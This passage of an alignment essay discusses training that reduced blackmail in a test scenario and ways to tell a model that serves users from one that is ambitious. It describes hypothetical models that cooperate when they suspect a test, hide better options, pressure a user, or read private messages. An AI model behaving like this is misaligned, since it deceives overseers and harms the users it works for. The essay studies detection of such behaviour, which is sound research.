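Another set of training material, quite unlike the test, showed the assistant advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. A user might ask, for example, whether to leak a rival's medical records. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens of this advice improved the assistant's own conduct as much as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that knowledge of right and wrong can turn into conduct, since the model learned to advise other people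 and then behaved better itself.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of bad behaviour fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the material resembled the test. Anthropic gave several reasons for expecting this, in a text reposted by MarketNews. One is that once a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on a few of the traits should bring out the rest. Another is that the stories should improve the model's general idea of what AI characters are like, which is also how the alignment pretraining experiment seems to have worked.

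Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later reinforcement learning would undo these gains. They gave several versions of a small Claude model further training aimed at harmlessness, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead throughout. This answers part of Byrnes's worry, but the experiment didn't test the training he fears most, which rewards success at difficult tasks by whatever means.

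Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Its near-perfect score didn't reveal how narrow its learning had been. The newer models have perfect scores on the test, but their better results on broader audits are much stronger evidence that they behave well in general.

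### How to tell service from good description

To find out whether a model serves people's preferences, researchers have to look at situations where serving them differs from describing or sharing them. In most everyday requests the three don't differ, as the first row of the table shows.

| Situation | Model that only continues text plausibly | Ambitious model | Model that serves Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
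| Ines asks for a speech | Writes a good one | Writes a good one | Writes a good one |
| Ines decides to quit the race | Does what assistants do in similar texts | Tries to change her mind | Helps her to quit |
| A rival product would suit her better | Says what assistants usually say | Hides it | Recommends it |
| An email reads like the start of a political thriller | May act out the thriller | Looks for an advantage | Asks her about it |

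One sign that a model only continues text is that its character changes when the text does. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik suggested that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent, but that the more important question is whether powerful models would care robustly. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters. This seems a fair test, because if a model helped Ines faithfully whatever anyone typed, she would have little reason to mind whether it was playing a part.

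An ambitious model is harder to detect because it has a reason to pass the tests. Suppose an investigator thinks the campaign model is equally likely to be devoted or ambitious. She tells it that the campaign will replace it if its strategy succeeds, then asks for its best strategy. A devoted model would provide it 95% of the time, and an ambitious model 30% of the time. If the model does so, the probability that it is devoted rises from 50% to 76%. But if an ambitious model would suspect a test and cooperate 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%.

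A model in training is in much the same position as the frightened poet who wrote an ode to the king. Its developers alter it when it gives the wrong answer, so its good behavior, like his praise, is weak evidence of what it prefers. As with the poet, the evidence is stronger when the model has no sign that anyone is watching, or when misbehaving would bring it a large and believable benefit.

Investigators can also compare a model's answers about human preferences with its behavior. They could ask one copy whether Ines would want her assistant to read her private messages, and watch whether another copy reads them. If the first copy answers no 98% of the time and the second reads the messages 20% of the time, ignorance of her preferences can't explain the difference, and training on more text about people would not remove it. A small gap would be encouraging, but only for the situations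 tested.

The best evidence would come from inside the model. One participant in the 2023 discussion asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences, given how little people understood about its motives. The same question applies to the claim that a model cares about those preferences. If researchers found separate internal representations of what Ines wants and what her assistant's raters reward, they could alter one at a time during a long task and see how the model's plans changed. If the model serves her, its plans should change when researchers alter its representation of her wishes, but not when they alter only its representation of what raters reward.
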